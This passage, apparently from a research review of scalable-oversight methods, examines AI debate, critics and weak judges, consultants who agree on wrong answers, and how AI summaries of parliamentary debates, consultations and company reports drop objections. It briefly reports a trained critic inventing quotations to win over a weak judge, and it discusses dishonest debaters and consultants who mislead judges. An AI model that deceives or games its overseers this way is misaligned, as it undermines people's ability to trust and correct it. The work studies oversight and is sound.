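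The gain from adding a critic depended heavily on how well the judge did without one. Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.69 in consultancy, which has no critic, and 0.83 in debate. With simpler instructions, it scored 0.77 and 0.85. The larger Qwen model, given the original instructions, scored 0.81 and 0.84. When the larger model also got the simpler instructions, the remaining gap was small enough to be chance. The debate score barely changed, so much of the original 14-point gain came from the judge's low score without a critic.

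### Testimony and checking

The researchers say a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

All five debaters were better at assessing answers than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of the problems and, as critics, correctly assessing 76% to 91% of the answers. The critic's lead over the judge, rather than this difference in skill, predicted which judges would benefit. Based on the published error counts, the larger Qwen critic's own verdicts would have scored about 0.86, while its judge scored 0.66 from the answer alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than a point better.

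A judge can check an answer itself by tracing the program, working out a puzzle's rule again or building a counterexample, or it can treat the critique as testimony, reporting what each side said and deciding whom to believe. The two judges that did not benefit checked less when there was a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved checking fell from 82% after a consultancy to 31% after a full debate and 16% after a short one.

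A problem called "Construct a tree" shows what a judge can lose by restating both sides. Given two numbers, n and s, the program has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if there is no such tree. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The larger Qwen model wrote a program that printed "No" if s was smaller than n, but this limit is too low. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which comes from attaching every other node directly to the root, so that the root's subtree has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1.

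When the judge read only the answer, it ran the three sample inputs and one easy case, filled in a table of ticks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the minimum total was 2n − 1. The judge worked this out itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. Three nodes give a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have printed "No", but it built a tree instead. The judge correctly rejected the program, which failed six of its ten hidden tests. The paper credits the judge with finding the input n = 3, s = 3, whereas a blog post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, credits the critic.

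Now suppose the judge had restated the debate like this:

> The critic says that the program's lower limit for s is too low. The proposer says that the limit is correct and that the program passes every sample.

Both sentences describe the positions fairly, but they no longer show that one line of arithmetic would settle the debate, so anyone who relied on them would have to guess which side was more believable. A summary that kept "n = 3, s = 3" could drop nearly everything else and still lead to the right verdict.

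The evidence that judges fail by treating critiques as testimony instead of checking them is weaker than it looks in the table. Claude Opus labeled which verdicts involved checking, and no person verified the labels. The main example of a judge ignoring a good objection is also mistaken, because the judge was right to reject the objection. According to both the paper and the blog post, a critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n = 0, and the judge dismissed this by inventing a special case in the code. But the transcript in the paper's appendix shows that the program given to the judge did have that special case. The program was wrong for a different reason, which the critic didn't give.

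The experiment cannot show which condition matters more, because neither was met in the same two pairs. Both of those pairs were also tested on code, while two of the three successful pairs worked on puzzles. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A judge that checked carefully might benefit even from a critic no better than itself, as long as the two made mistakes on different problems.

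In the three pairs that gained, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts and skipped the judge. Debate needs a judge because the critic may not be trustworthy, but these critics were free to give their own verdicts, and nobody had trained them to win. The results don't show whether the judges' checks would have caught a deceptive critic.

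### Removing the rebuttals

The short debates test what a judge loses when someone cuts the later speeches. Without those speeches, Gemini 3 Flash reached a different verdict on 1 of 120 puzzles (0.8%), Opus 4.5 on 7 of 119 (5.9%), and Qwen3.5-35B on 36 of 976 programming problems (3.7%). Some of those changes may be noise, since a model can give different verdicts on the same text.

These percentages directly measure decision fidelity, and they are high. The researchers also compared accuracy, since the right answers were known, and neither version was reliably better for these three judges. The short version used about half as many tokens in total.

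The later speeches were therefore mostly redundant for these judges, possibly in part because the critics often repeated themselves. In a problem called "The Tournament", a critic rejected a correct program after tracing it wrongly, leaving out a line that lowers a counter. The proposer pointed out the omitted line, but the critic repeated the same trace.

That exchange is also an argument for keeping rebuttals. If the faulty trace had fooled the judge, only the proposer's reply would have exposed it. Cutting replies did little harm on average because such cases were uncommon. Critics rejected a correct answer in at most 1.7% of puzzles and between 3.0% and 10.7% of programming problems. Replies would be more valuable if critics invented faults more often.

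Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge on code, changed its verdict on 13.4% of problems when it saw the rebuttals. It went from rejecting to accepting an answer 104 times and from accepting to rejecting 28 times. With the rebuttals, it accepted wrong answers in 14.9% of problems instead of 11.1%, and rejected right ones in 7.5% instead of 11.4%. Its overall error rate stayed at about 22.5%, so accuracy alone wouldn't have shown the change. For a developer using this judge's verdicts as rewards, the shorter debate, without rebuttals, was arguably better, although the critic hadn't improved the judge's score.

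These findings do not justify removing rebuttals during training. A critic trained on the judge's verdicts has more to gain from false claims when no one can rebut them. In the DeepMind training experiment, the critic began inventing quotations when the judge was weak, and that judge was most reliable when the solver could reply. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates between models that are not being trained, and suggest that later speeches might give a model in training more varied examples to learn from.

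The result from code and logic tasks may not carry over to other subjects. A judge can trace a program or compare two grids without the proposer's help. But if a critic says that a policy report ignores the best evidence, the judge may need the proposer's reply to learn that the report discusses it on page 60. Even mathematics caused problems in the researchers' pilot debates, because models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, and a critic could refute those steps without refuting the answer.

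### When a judge can check only a few facts

Checking can also introduce errors. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the larger pair's Qwen judge overruled them, claiming that a line of code would overwrite the wrong item in a list. The line above it prevents this. The judge had been instructed to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests. Removing those instructions raised this judge's consultancy score, as described above, but lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores.

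A small experiment in 2026 tested judges that could check a few facts in a source but could not read it. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of a fictional continent and debated a question about it, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy. One copy argued for the right answer and the other for a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask an "oracle", another copy of the model that had the description, whether the text supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure is based on 318 debates.

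| Judge | No questions | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse when they could ask questions. For the larger judge, the dishonest side's wins rose from 6 debates to 28 with a single question. With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, but this covered only 39 debates, and it would probably have made at most one mistake in them without questions. Some of the smaller judge's differences could be due to chance.

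About 60% of the larger judge's new errors came from misleading answers by the oracle. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text reported the payment but mentioned no dispute. The oracle should have replied that the text did not address this, but it answered no, which made a largely true statement look false. A better oracle could prevent many of these errors.

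The smaller judge's errors are harder to fix. In about 80% of its new errors, it asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then took the oracle's confirmation as a reason to believe the debater's whole case. Suppose a debater says that a state kept control of its mountain passes and that its economy therefore grew stronger. Confirming that the state kept the passes doesn't show that its economy grew stronger.

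A judge who can ask the oracle only one question has to decide which claim matters most, and that is difficult for a weak judge. In cross-examination, the opponent makes that choice. The experiment could have tested this approach by letting each debater choose one of the other's claims to send to the oracle. An honest debater would have little reason to pick a claim that was true and irrelevant.

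### When both sides agree before the judge decides

The two sides could also try to resolve their disagreement before the judge sees it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using difficult multiple-choice questions from three collections, mostly at graduate level. Two models, called consultants, answered each question separately, and the experiment used only the 620 disagreements in which one of them was right. GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking.

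On each turn, a consultant reads the other consultant's latest answer and reasoning. It lists every point of conflict and says whose argument is stronger or whether they are tied. It then keeps or switches its answer, writes four to six steps of reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The process stops when the consultants agree or after five turns.

One question asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. Claude first chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, and GPT-4o chose 6. Each found the other's argument persuasive, so they swapped answers, then swapped back on the next turn. On the third turn, GPT-4o returned to 3/7, and Claude kept 3/7 after noticing that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out one of the sevens.

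The paper is inconsistent about how much of this the judge reads. In its formal description, the judge receives the full transcript. The prompt in its appendix instructs the judge to read the whole conversation, but the example contains only the question, each consultant's latest answer and reasoning steps, the number of turns used and whether they agree. If the judge received only this, it would not have seen that GPT-4o changed its answer three times and Claude twice in the puzzle about 24, nor would it have seen the lists of conflicts or the confidence ratings.

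In that case, the judge read the consultants' own summary of their final positions. In the ordinary debates used for comparison, it read up to 1,500 words, with five rounds of up to 150 words from each side. The experiment may therefore have changed how much the judge read as well as how the two sides behaved. Giving judges only the final speeches from the ordinary debates would help separate the two effects.

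### Why the weakest judges gained

On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time after a collaborative discussion and 49.2% after a debate, where a coin toss between the two answers would score 50%. Collaboration did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Always choosing the stronger consultant's first answer would have done slightly better than collaboration, at 64.6%, but a judge would not know which consultant was stronger. When Jiang and colleagues removed questions until each consultant had been right about half the time, collaboration still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

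The judges contributed very little to these results. Each pair of consultants ended up agreeing on at least 96% of its questions. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, approved 605 of 607 agreements, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on how often the consultants agreed on the right answer.

Weak judges gained most from collaborative discussions because they only have to accept the result, which any model can do. In a debate, they have to choose between two expert arguments, which they do badly. On the graduate science questions argued by GPT-4o and Claude, Gemma-3-4B was right 50.0% of the time after debates and GPT-4o-mini 63.9%. After collaborative discussions, they were almost level, at 65.9% and 67.5%.

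A stronger judge can learn more from watching the two sides disagree, which it can't do if they settle the matter first. For this pair of consultants, Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges on each collection by how well they answered the questions without help. Compared with debate, collaboration raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points and lowered that of the other two by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

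This pattern is plausible but not well established, because it rests on one pair of consultants and the ranking depended on small differences. On the graduate science questions, Gemma ranked above GPT-4o-mini because it answered 33 of 126 correctly without help, while GPT-4o-mini answered 31 correctly. Yet Gemma gained 15.9 points from collaboration and GPT-4o-mini gained 3.6.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

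Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both consultants settle on a wrong answer. On every question in the experiment, one of the two started with the right answer, so each trap means that a consultant gave it up. The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini approved at least 215 of these wrong agreements. It rejected only two agreements, right or wrong.

The worst results came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Claude started with the right answer on 63.6% of the questions where it and GPT-4o disagreed, but after the two had talked, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was right only 38.6% of the time. The judge was right 58.0% of the time when it instead read separate arguments from consultants who had not spoken to each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that several turns may be too hard to follow on such complex questions. But the judge usually just approved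 the answer the two models had agreed on, so it seems more likely that Claude was often persuaded to give up the right answer.

The consultants were nearly as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so the confidence ratings would have been of little use for spotting errors. The researchers also assumed that the consultants were honest and followed instructions. A dishonest consultant that could persuade its partner would then need to do very little to persuade the judge.

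A judge could guard against some of these traps if it saw both original answers and the argument that changed a consultant's mind, because it could then check that argument. A full transcript would include this information, but an agreed account may leave it out, since both sides present the same conclusion and neither has a reason to mention the objection it dropped.

This safeguard would not catch an error that both consultants made from the start. The experiment left out questions with such shared errors, so it does not show how common they are. The code and puzzle tests give some idea, because each critic was the same model as the proposer it assessed. The critics endorsed between about a fifth and a half of the wrong answers, and Opus 4.6 approved half of its own wrong grids. A judge would see no disagreement in these cases, however much of the transcript it read. One remedy is to assign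 a debater to argue against the agreed answer, although that debater may miss the same error and will sometimes have to attack a correct answer.

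## What AI summaries of parliamentary debates and public consultations leave out

When two debaters settle their differences before the judge reads anything, an objection can disappear because neither side has a reason to keep it. A separate model that summarises a finished debate has no side to defend, but it may drop objections too. The closest evidence on how often such summaries omit objections comes from AI summaries of European Parliament debates and of thousands of Americans' opinions on policy questions.

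Researchers could test a summary's content fidelity by checking which arguments and speakers remained in it, but they had no correct verdict to compare the summary with.

### A graph of arguments for and against

Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, turned debates and their summaries into graphs. Each graph has a point for every provision (a numbered paragraph of the resolution under debate) and for every argument about it. Lines show which arguments support or attack a provision or another argument. Rebutting an argument against a provision counts in the provision's favour. A debate and its summary use different words, so the researchers compared the two graphs at the provisions, which appear in both.

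Every provision has a strength between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, then supporters raise it and attackers lower it. Speech arguments start at 0.2, a value the researchers chose because it gave reasonable results in early trials. Their formula, DF-QuAD, first combines the supporters into one number, S, and the attackers into another, A. For arguments with strengths v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is:

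1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

If b is the starting strength, the final strength is:

b + (1 − b)(S − A), if S is greater than A

b − b(A − S), otherwise

Suppose a provision has two arguments for it and two against, each with a strength of 0.2. Each pair has a combined strength of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the pairs cancel out and the provision's score stays at 0.50. A summary can change this score even if everything it includes is accurate. If it drops one argument against the provision, the combined strength of the opposing arguments falls to 0.20 and the score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58. If it drops both, the score rises to 0.68.

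The strength of an argument made in a speech changes in the same way. If another argument of strength 0.20 attacks it, its strength falls from 0.20 to 0.16 before it counts for or against the provision.

The researchers used the graphs to measure five things:

- Relevance is the share of arguments that connect to at least one provision.
- The pro-con ratio is the share of the arguments about a provision that favour it.
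- Acceptability asks whether a provision belongs to a set of arguments that can defend itself against every attack, and whether this is equally true in the debate and the summary.
- Balance is the share of provisions that stay on the same side of 0.5.
- Accuracy is the share of provisions whose strength stays within 0.1 of its original value.

Acceptability turned out to be uninformative. No provision qualified in any of the graphs, so every summary received a perfect score.

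### Similar scores, different balance

Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku each summarised two debates from 2006–2008. The table compares three standard scores with the balance and accuracy measures.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-2) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
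| Support in the source (entailment) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Balance | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

All four summaries had a BERTScore between 0.82 and 0.84, but they kept the balance for only 19% to 53% of the provisions. The published percentages are consistent with 27 provisions in the first debate, in which case Haiku kept the balance for five. In the second debate, the average share of arguments in favour of a provision rose from 50% to 65% in Haiku's summary and to 52% in Sonnet's.

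At least 93% of the arguments in the summaries had some connection to a provision, but the summaries changed how much opposition the provisions appeared to face.

The researchers' main example is Provision 15 in the second debate, on the internal market and globalisation. It asked the European Commission and member states to continue the "Better Regulation" programme and report on progress. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. The provision therefore seemed to have overwhelming support in Haiku's summary, although it had met slight opposition in the debate.

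The graph of Haiku's summary linked three supporting sentences and one attack to this provision. The attack was Kyriacos Triantaphyllides's complaint that the report might worsen inequality by helping large companies. Sonnet's summary had five supporting sentences and six attacks. Two of those attacks were missing from the attacks in Haiku's version: the same speaker's statistics on global inequality and Godfrey Bloom's objection to protecting failing national economies.

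### Why standard scores miss an omission

ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that two texts share, so it gives a low score to any summary in new words, even a fair one. BERTScore uses a language model to match words by meaning, so paraphrasing lowers the score less. But speeches for and against a provision share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a summary can leave out one side and still resemble the debate.

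An entailment score comes from a model that checks whether the sentences of a summary follow from the source. The check can catch invented claims but not missing ones. The contract summary that left out Schedule F would pass, because each of its sentences is true.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) illustrates the problem with a toy example. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks this is a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of the exchange, first as a whole and then by comparing what each speaker said with what the summary attributed to that speaker.

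| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The fair paraphrase gets the lowest score on both whole-text measures, below a summary that reverses two people's positions. Scoring each speaker separately puts the paraphrase above the two bad summaries, but only by about 0.05. A long debate with many paraphrases could easily hide a difference that small.

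These scores are still somewhat informative. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) compared automatic scores with two legal experts' ratings of how well 87 summaries of court opinions covered the key arguments. The correlation with the experts' average rating was 0.54 for ROUGE-1, which counts single words, and 0.52 for BERTScore, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The paper's own method, which breaks each key argument into small facts and uses a model to check whether the summary contains them, reached 0.59 with GPT-4o.

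That test favored the standard scores because Elaraby and Litman compared the summaries with a list of key arguments that someone had already picked out, instead of with the full court opinion. In their larger collection, the sentences that carried the legal argument made up less than 8% of the text, so a score based on the whole opinion would give most of its weight to the rest.

Better entailment models may not solve the problem either. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) examined six scores designed to detect factual errors. All six changed, to varying degrees, when a summary was reworded but kept the same meaning.

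### How much of the lost balance is real

The balance figures also have problems. A provision at exactly 0.50 in the debate has to stay there, so a move to 0.52 counts as a failure, while a move from 0.60 to 0.90 counts as a success because it stays above the midpoint. The published strengths for Sonnet's summary of the second debate appear to include one case of each.

The accuracy measure handles both cases more sensibly, but its formula gives less and less weight to extra arguments. Suppose 40 speeches support a provision and 20 attack it. Both combined strengths are close to 1, so they nearly cancel out and the provision ends at 0.51. A summary with four supporters and two attackers keeps the two-to-one ratio but gives the provision a strength of 0.62, so it fails the 0.1 test. A strength near 0.5 may therefore reflect a long debate rather than evenly matched sides.

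*Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) describes this saturation as a known weakness of the QuAD family of formulas, in which further attackers make no difference once one attacker has a strength of 1. According to *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), another popular formula, QEM, has a property called strict monotonicity that DF-QuAD lacks. Repeating the comparison with QEM would show how much the results depend on the formula.

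Haiku's 0.89 for provision 15 is also higher than its direct arguments can explain. Three supporters and one attacker, each at 0.2, would give 0.64, so links among the arguments must account for the rest. The five supporters and six attackers in Sonnet's summary would give 0.47, the same as in the original debate.

The most likely cause is that the researchers built the graphs differently. In the debate graph, an argument from a speech can support or attack only arguments that came before it. A summary has no such order, so the researchers allowed loops, in which two sentences support each other. Two sentences that start at 0.2 then raise each other to 0.36, then to 0.49, and eventually almost to 1. The instructions for labelling the links treated agreement as support, so any two sentences that agreed could form a loop.

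If a provision's supporters have reached 1 and its only attacker is still at 0.2, the provision's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. That is almost exactly the result for provision 15, and four of the other six published strengths for Haiku's summary are 0.90. Haiku's summary lost most of the opposition, but that loss probably explains a rise from 0.47 to about 0.64 better than it explains a rise to 0.89.

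The graphs also contain mistakes. Claude Haiku labelled each pair of sentences as support, attack or no relation. On 481 test pairs, it agreed with human experts in EU politics 68% of the time. The experts agreed with one another on 76.6%, which means many pairs were hard to classify. Some of the links for provision 15 look doubtful. For example, Triantaphyllides's complaint about large companies has little bearing on whether the Better Regulation programme should continue.

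Cunningham and colleagues tried starting strengths of 0.15 and 0.25 as well as 0.2, and the results changed little. A more useful check would be to build two graphs from the same debate, labelling each from scratch, and count the provisions that change sides. That would show how much apparent loss comes from labelling errors alone.

The researchers asked the models only for "a comprehensive summary" in full paragraphs. They did not mention the provisions or ask the models to keep the objections to each one. Someone preparing a summary for a judge would at least name the question in dispute. The study shows that a fluent summary can make a contested proposal look popular, but because it used two debates and a generic request, it gives a poor estimate of how often a well-instructed model would do this.

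### Speakers in the middle

In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues examined which speakers AI summaries leave out. They had five models produce 2,000 summaries from 1,242 speeches in 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. Another model then reconstructed what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers used BERTScore to compare this with the original speech. Three experts checked a sample of 30 reconstructions and judged 96% of the extractions accurate.

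Most of the models favoured some speakers over others depending on when they spoke in the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, while the smaller Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late speakers and often left out those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the published regression implies a score of about 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for someone halfway through the debate and 0.22 for the last. The first speakers may have given fuller speeches, since European Parliament debates usually open with the member responsible for the report. This cannot fully explain the pattern, because the models summarised the same debates but favoured different positions in the speaking order.

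Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not reduce the bias, but dividing the work into steps did. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then wrote one summary of all the positions, another of all the arguments, and so on, and finally combined these summaries.

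With this method, the implied scores for Claude Sonnet 4 were 0.38 for the first speaker, 0.26 for the middle one and 0.28 for the last. The middle speaker's score rose, but the first speaker's fell by almost as much. In a summary of fixed length, giving one speaker more space leaves less for the others, and an opening speech may deserve more space than a later speech that repeats it.

The researchers also found differences by language and party. Summaries were less faithful to speakers of languages with little text online, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Errors in those translations may be partly responsible, and multilingual similarity scores are also less reliable for such languages. The Claude models included more of what left-of-centre members said than of what other members said, but they did not misreport the other members noticeably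 more often.

Phi-4 showed a similar preference only after the step-by-step method had reduced its bias towards late speakers. Before that, it omitted so many people that differences between parties were impossible to detect. A test can therefore miss one kind of bias because another kind is more severe.

### Three thousand opinions on ten questions

A public consultation collects many separate opinions, which don't reply to one another and whose order doesn't matter. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 3,000 such opinions, called DeliberationBank, by asking 300 Americans about each of ten subjects, including tariffs, tipping and compulsory vaccination during epidemics.

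Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each gave their own view on one of the questions and then rated a summary of other people's views. They rated how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

Zhu and colleagues then asked AI models to predict these ratings. The models saw each rater's own opinion as well as the summary, but the correlation between their predictions and the human ratings never exceeded 0.4. People who share an opinion may still rate a summary differently, so even an ideal model would fall short of a correlation of 1. Still, the result is a reason not to let one AI model certify that another has summarised a debate fairly.

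The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human ratings. Its ratings had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's. On two new questions, about school phone bans and flexible working, its rank correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23, compared with 0.38 to 0.49 on the ten original questions. It had apparently learned much more about those questions than about what makes a summary fair. Using such a grader on AI debates would require human ratings of summaries in each new field.

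DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models. To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented these self-described minorities less well than the other participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

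A broader test used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten original questions. The average gap was 0.036, or roughly 0.3 points on the human raters' five-point scale, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The gap appeared with every model and every subject, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest.

Part of the gap may come from the grader rather than the summaries. DeliberationJudge could give unusual opinions lower scores just because they resemble other text less, and the random groups do not rule this out. Researchers could test this by adding the missing views to a summary by hand and seeing whether the gap closes. Even a proportionate summary would leave some gap, because an opinion that 5% of people hold would take up about 5% of the space.

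A small average gap can still hide complete omissions, since a summary may cover most unusual opinions reasonably well but drop a few altogether. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that summaries can suppress minority views while staying close in meaning to the source.

When Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, a comment's position had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. Their abstract warns that the order of comments may bias AI summaries, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest.

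Repetition may explain the contrast with the parliamentary results. When hundreds of people give short answers to one question, a comment in the middle of the list probably resembles many others, so the summary can still include its author's view even if the model overlooks that comment. If the model overlooks a point that only one member of parliament raised, the summary leaves it out. The two studies also tested different models, so this explanation is a guess.

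### What a judge can afford to lose

A citizen who reads a summary of a parliamentary debate may reasonably want to know how many members opposed a proposal, which parties they came from and whether anyone spoke for a particular region. But a judge who has to decide whether an answer is correct needs any objection that settles the question, even if only one speaker raised it and everyone else ignored it. The judge loses nothing when ten speakers raise the same objection and the summary reports it once.

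The contract example shows how far these aims can diverge. If the claim that the buyer may cancel is treated as a provision, Clause 12 and the standard letter support it, while Schedule F attacks it. The sentence about the contract's two-year length supports Schedule F, because the suspension lasts for three years. The formula gives the claim's two supporters a combined strength of 0.36. The contract's length raises Schedule F from 0.20 to the same strength, so the claim ends at exactly 0.50.

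The graph shows a tie, although the six sentences make it clear that the buyer is not allowed to cancel. A summary that omits Schedule F raises the claim's score to 0.68 and rightly fails the balance measure. But a summary with only Schedule F and the contract's length would lower the score to 0.32 and fail both the balance and accuracy measures, even though it gives the lawyer the right answer.

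Giving every argument the same starting strength may suit a parliamentary debate, where the researchers had no reason to prefer one member's opinion to another's, but it does not suit a dispute about a program or a proof. In the debate about the tree-building program, one test case proved the program wrong, yet a faithful count of the arguments on each side would treat it as one point among several.

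A judge, unlike a citizen, cares about the omission of particular groups only because it can remove correct arguments. A model that tends to skip people who speak Estonian, for example, will also skip the correct objections they make. With two AI debaters there are no such groups, and the nearest equivalent is a point that appears only once in the transcript. The results on minority views suggest that summaries are more likely to omit such points than those both sides repeat.

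Both kinds of reader need to know who said what, though a judge needs less detail. The name of the person who raised an objection has little bearing on whether it is true, but a judge does need to know whether a statement came from the side defending an answer or the side attacking it. A summary that swaps the two sides can turn a refutation into a concession.

Position bias could do the most harm to a judge because, in a debate with several rounds, the opening speeches contain each side's claims and the rebuttals come in the middle and at the end. A summariser that favours the beginning, as the Claude models did in 2025, would tend to keep a false claim and lose the reply that exposed it. The effect may be slight in a transcript of 600 or 900 words, which is far shorter than most parliamentary debates. It would be more dangerous in the very long records that METR's investigators had to review.

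The step-by-step method could be adapted to reduce this risk. A model would first list each claim in the debate with the objection to it and the reply, then write the summary. This would make it easy to see which objections had no reply and which ones the summary had dropped. The model would still have to recognise which of two conflicting statements answers the other, a task similar to the labelling that Claude Haiku got right about two thirds of the time.

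## How decisions change when the reader gets a summary instead of the full text

Omitting an objection from a summary harms a judge's decision only if the verdict depended on that objection. A short search of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment comparing judges' verdicts from full transcripts with verdicts from summaries of the same AI debates.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared what happens when a weak judge reads a debate, a consultancy, or only the answer. None of these is a summary of a debate. A summary rewrites what both sides said and can change the emphasis even of the points it keeps.

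A direct test would not be hard to run. Carro and colleagues have published the data and code for their experiments, which used 200 debates with known right answers. Longer debates would make a better test, though, because these are at most 600 words long and leave a summariser little to remove.

Three experiments from 2026 compared full and shortened versions of other texts: company reports, medical videos and passages retrieved to answer questions. In all three, the reader was an AI model.

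### Twenty bullets from a company report

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, studied financial disclosures by large US companies in the S&P 100. They used 300 management reports (the sections of quarterly filings in which managers explain the results) and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. A language model compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

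Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as investors. They read either the document or the bullets and gave probabilities for three outcomes in the next quarter: a return below −5% (bearish), between −5% and +5% (neutral), or above +5% (bullish). The researchers averaged the probabilities from three readings of each text and took the most probable outcome as the decision. The flip rate is how often the bullets led to a different decision from the document.

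They also measured smaller changes of mind, using the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

d = ½ × (|change in bearish| + |change in neutral| + |change in bullish|)

Suppose a reader of the full report assigns probabilities of 20% bearish, 50% neutral and 30% bullish, and a reader of the bullets assigns 10%, 40% and 50%. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the decision changes from neutral to bullish. If the reader of the bullets had assigned 20%, 45% and 35%, the distance would be 0.05 and the decision would stay neutral.

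A model's decision can also change when it reads the same document again, so Lee and colleagues measured that too. The table shows how often the decision changed with each kind of text.

| Text the investor model read | Management reports | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Bullets, ordinary instructions | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Bullets merged from two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
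| Bullets, instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| One of two summaries, chosen after source checks | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Document with low-information words deleted | 49.8% | 59.7% |

With ordinary instructions, the bullets changed nearly a third of the decisions about management reports. The last row shows LLMLingua, a program that deletes words instead of writing a summary. At the same degree of compression, it did much more damage than any of the summaries.

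On 150 of the documents, the researchers tried summary limits from 5 to 40 bullets. Longer summaries changed the probabilities less, but decisions still flipped far more often than they did on rereading.

In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues did not compare these decisions with later share prices, so we can't tell whether the changed decisions were better or worse. Even so, someone who read the summary would often have acted differently from someone who read the document.

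### Figures without their caveats

To find out what the summaries lost, Lee and colleagues used a model to split the management reports into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in sales. Context facts affect how an investor should read a headline fact, for instance by showing that the whole rise came from one unusual order. The rest are boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of the facts in the bulleted summaries. Earnings calls lost much less context, probably because they were shorter and more of their facts fitted into 20 bullets.

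The researchers then took summaries that had changed a decision and added the missing context facts. This restored the original decision in 37% of the cases involving management reports, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% with the context facts and 19% to 27% with the other facts. Missing context therefore seems to cause some of the changes, but adding it back did not reverse most of them.

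The ordinary instructions probably made the problem worse. They required exactly one fact or figure per bullet and told the model not to combine facts. A summariser that followed them would need a separate bullet for each caveat, and with only 20 bullets it had a reason to leave caveats out.

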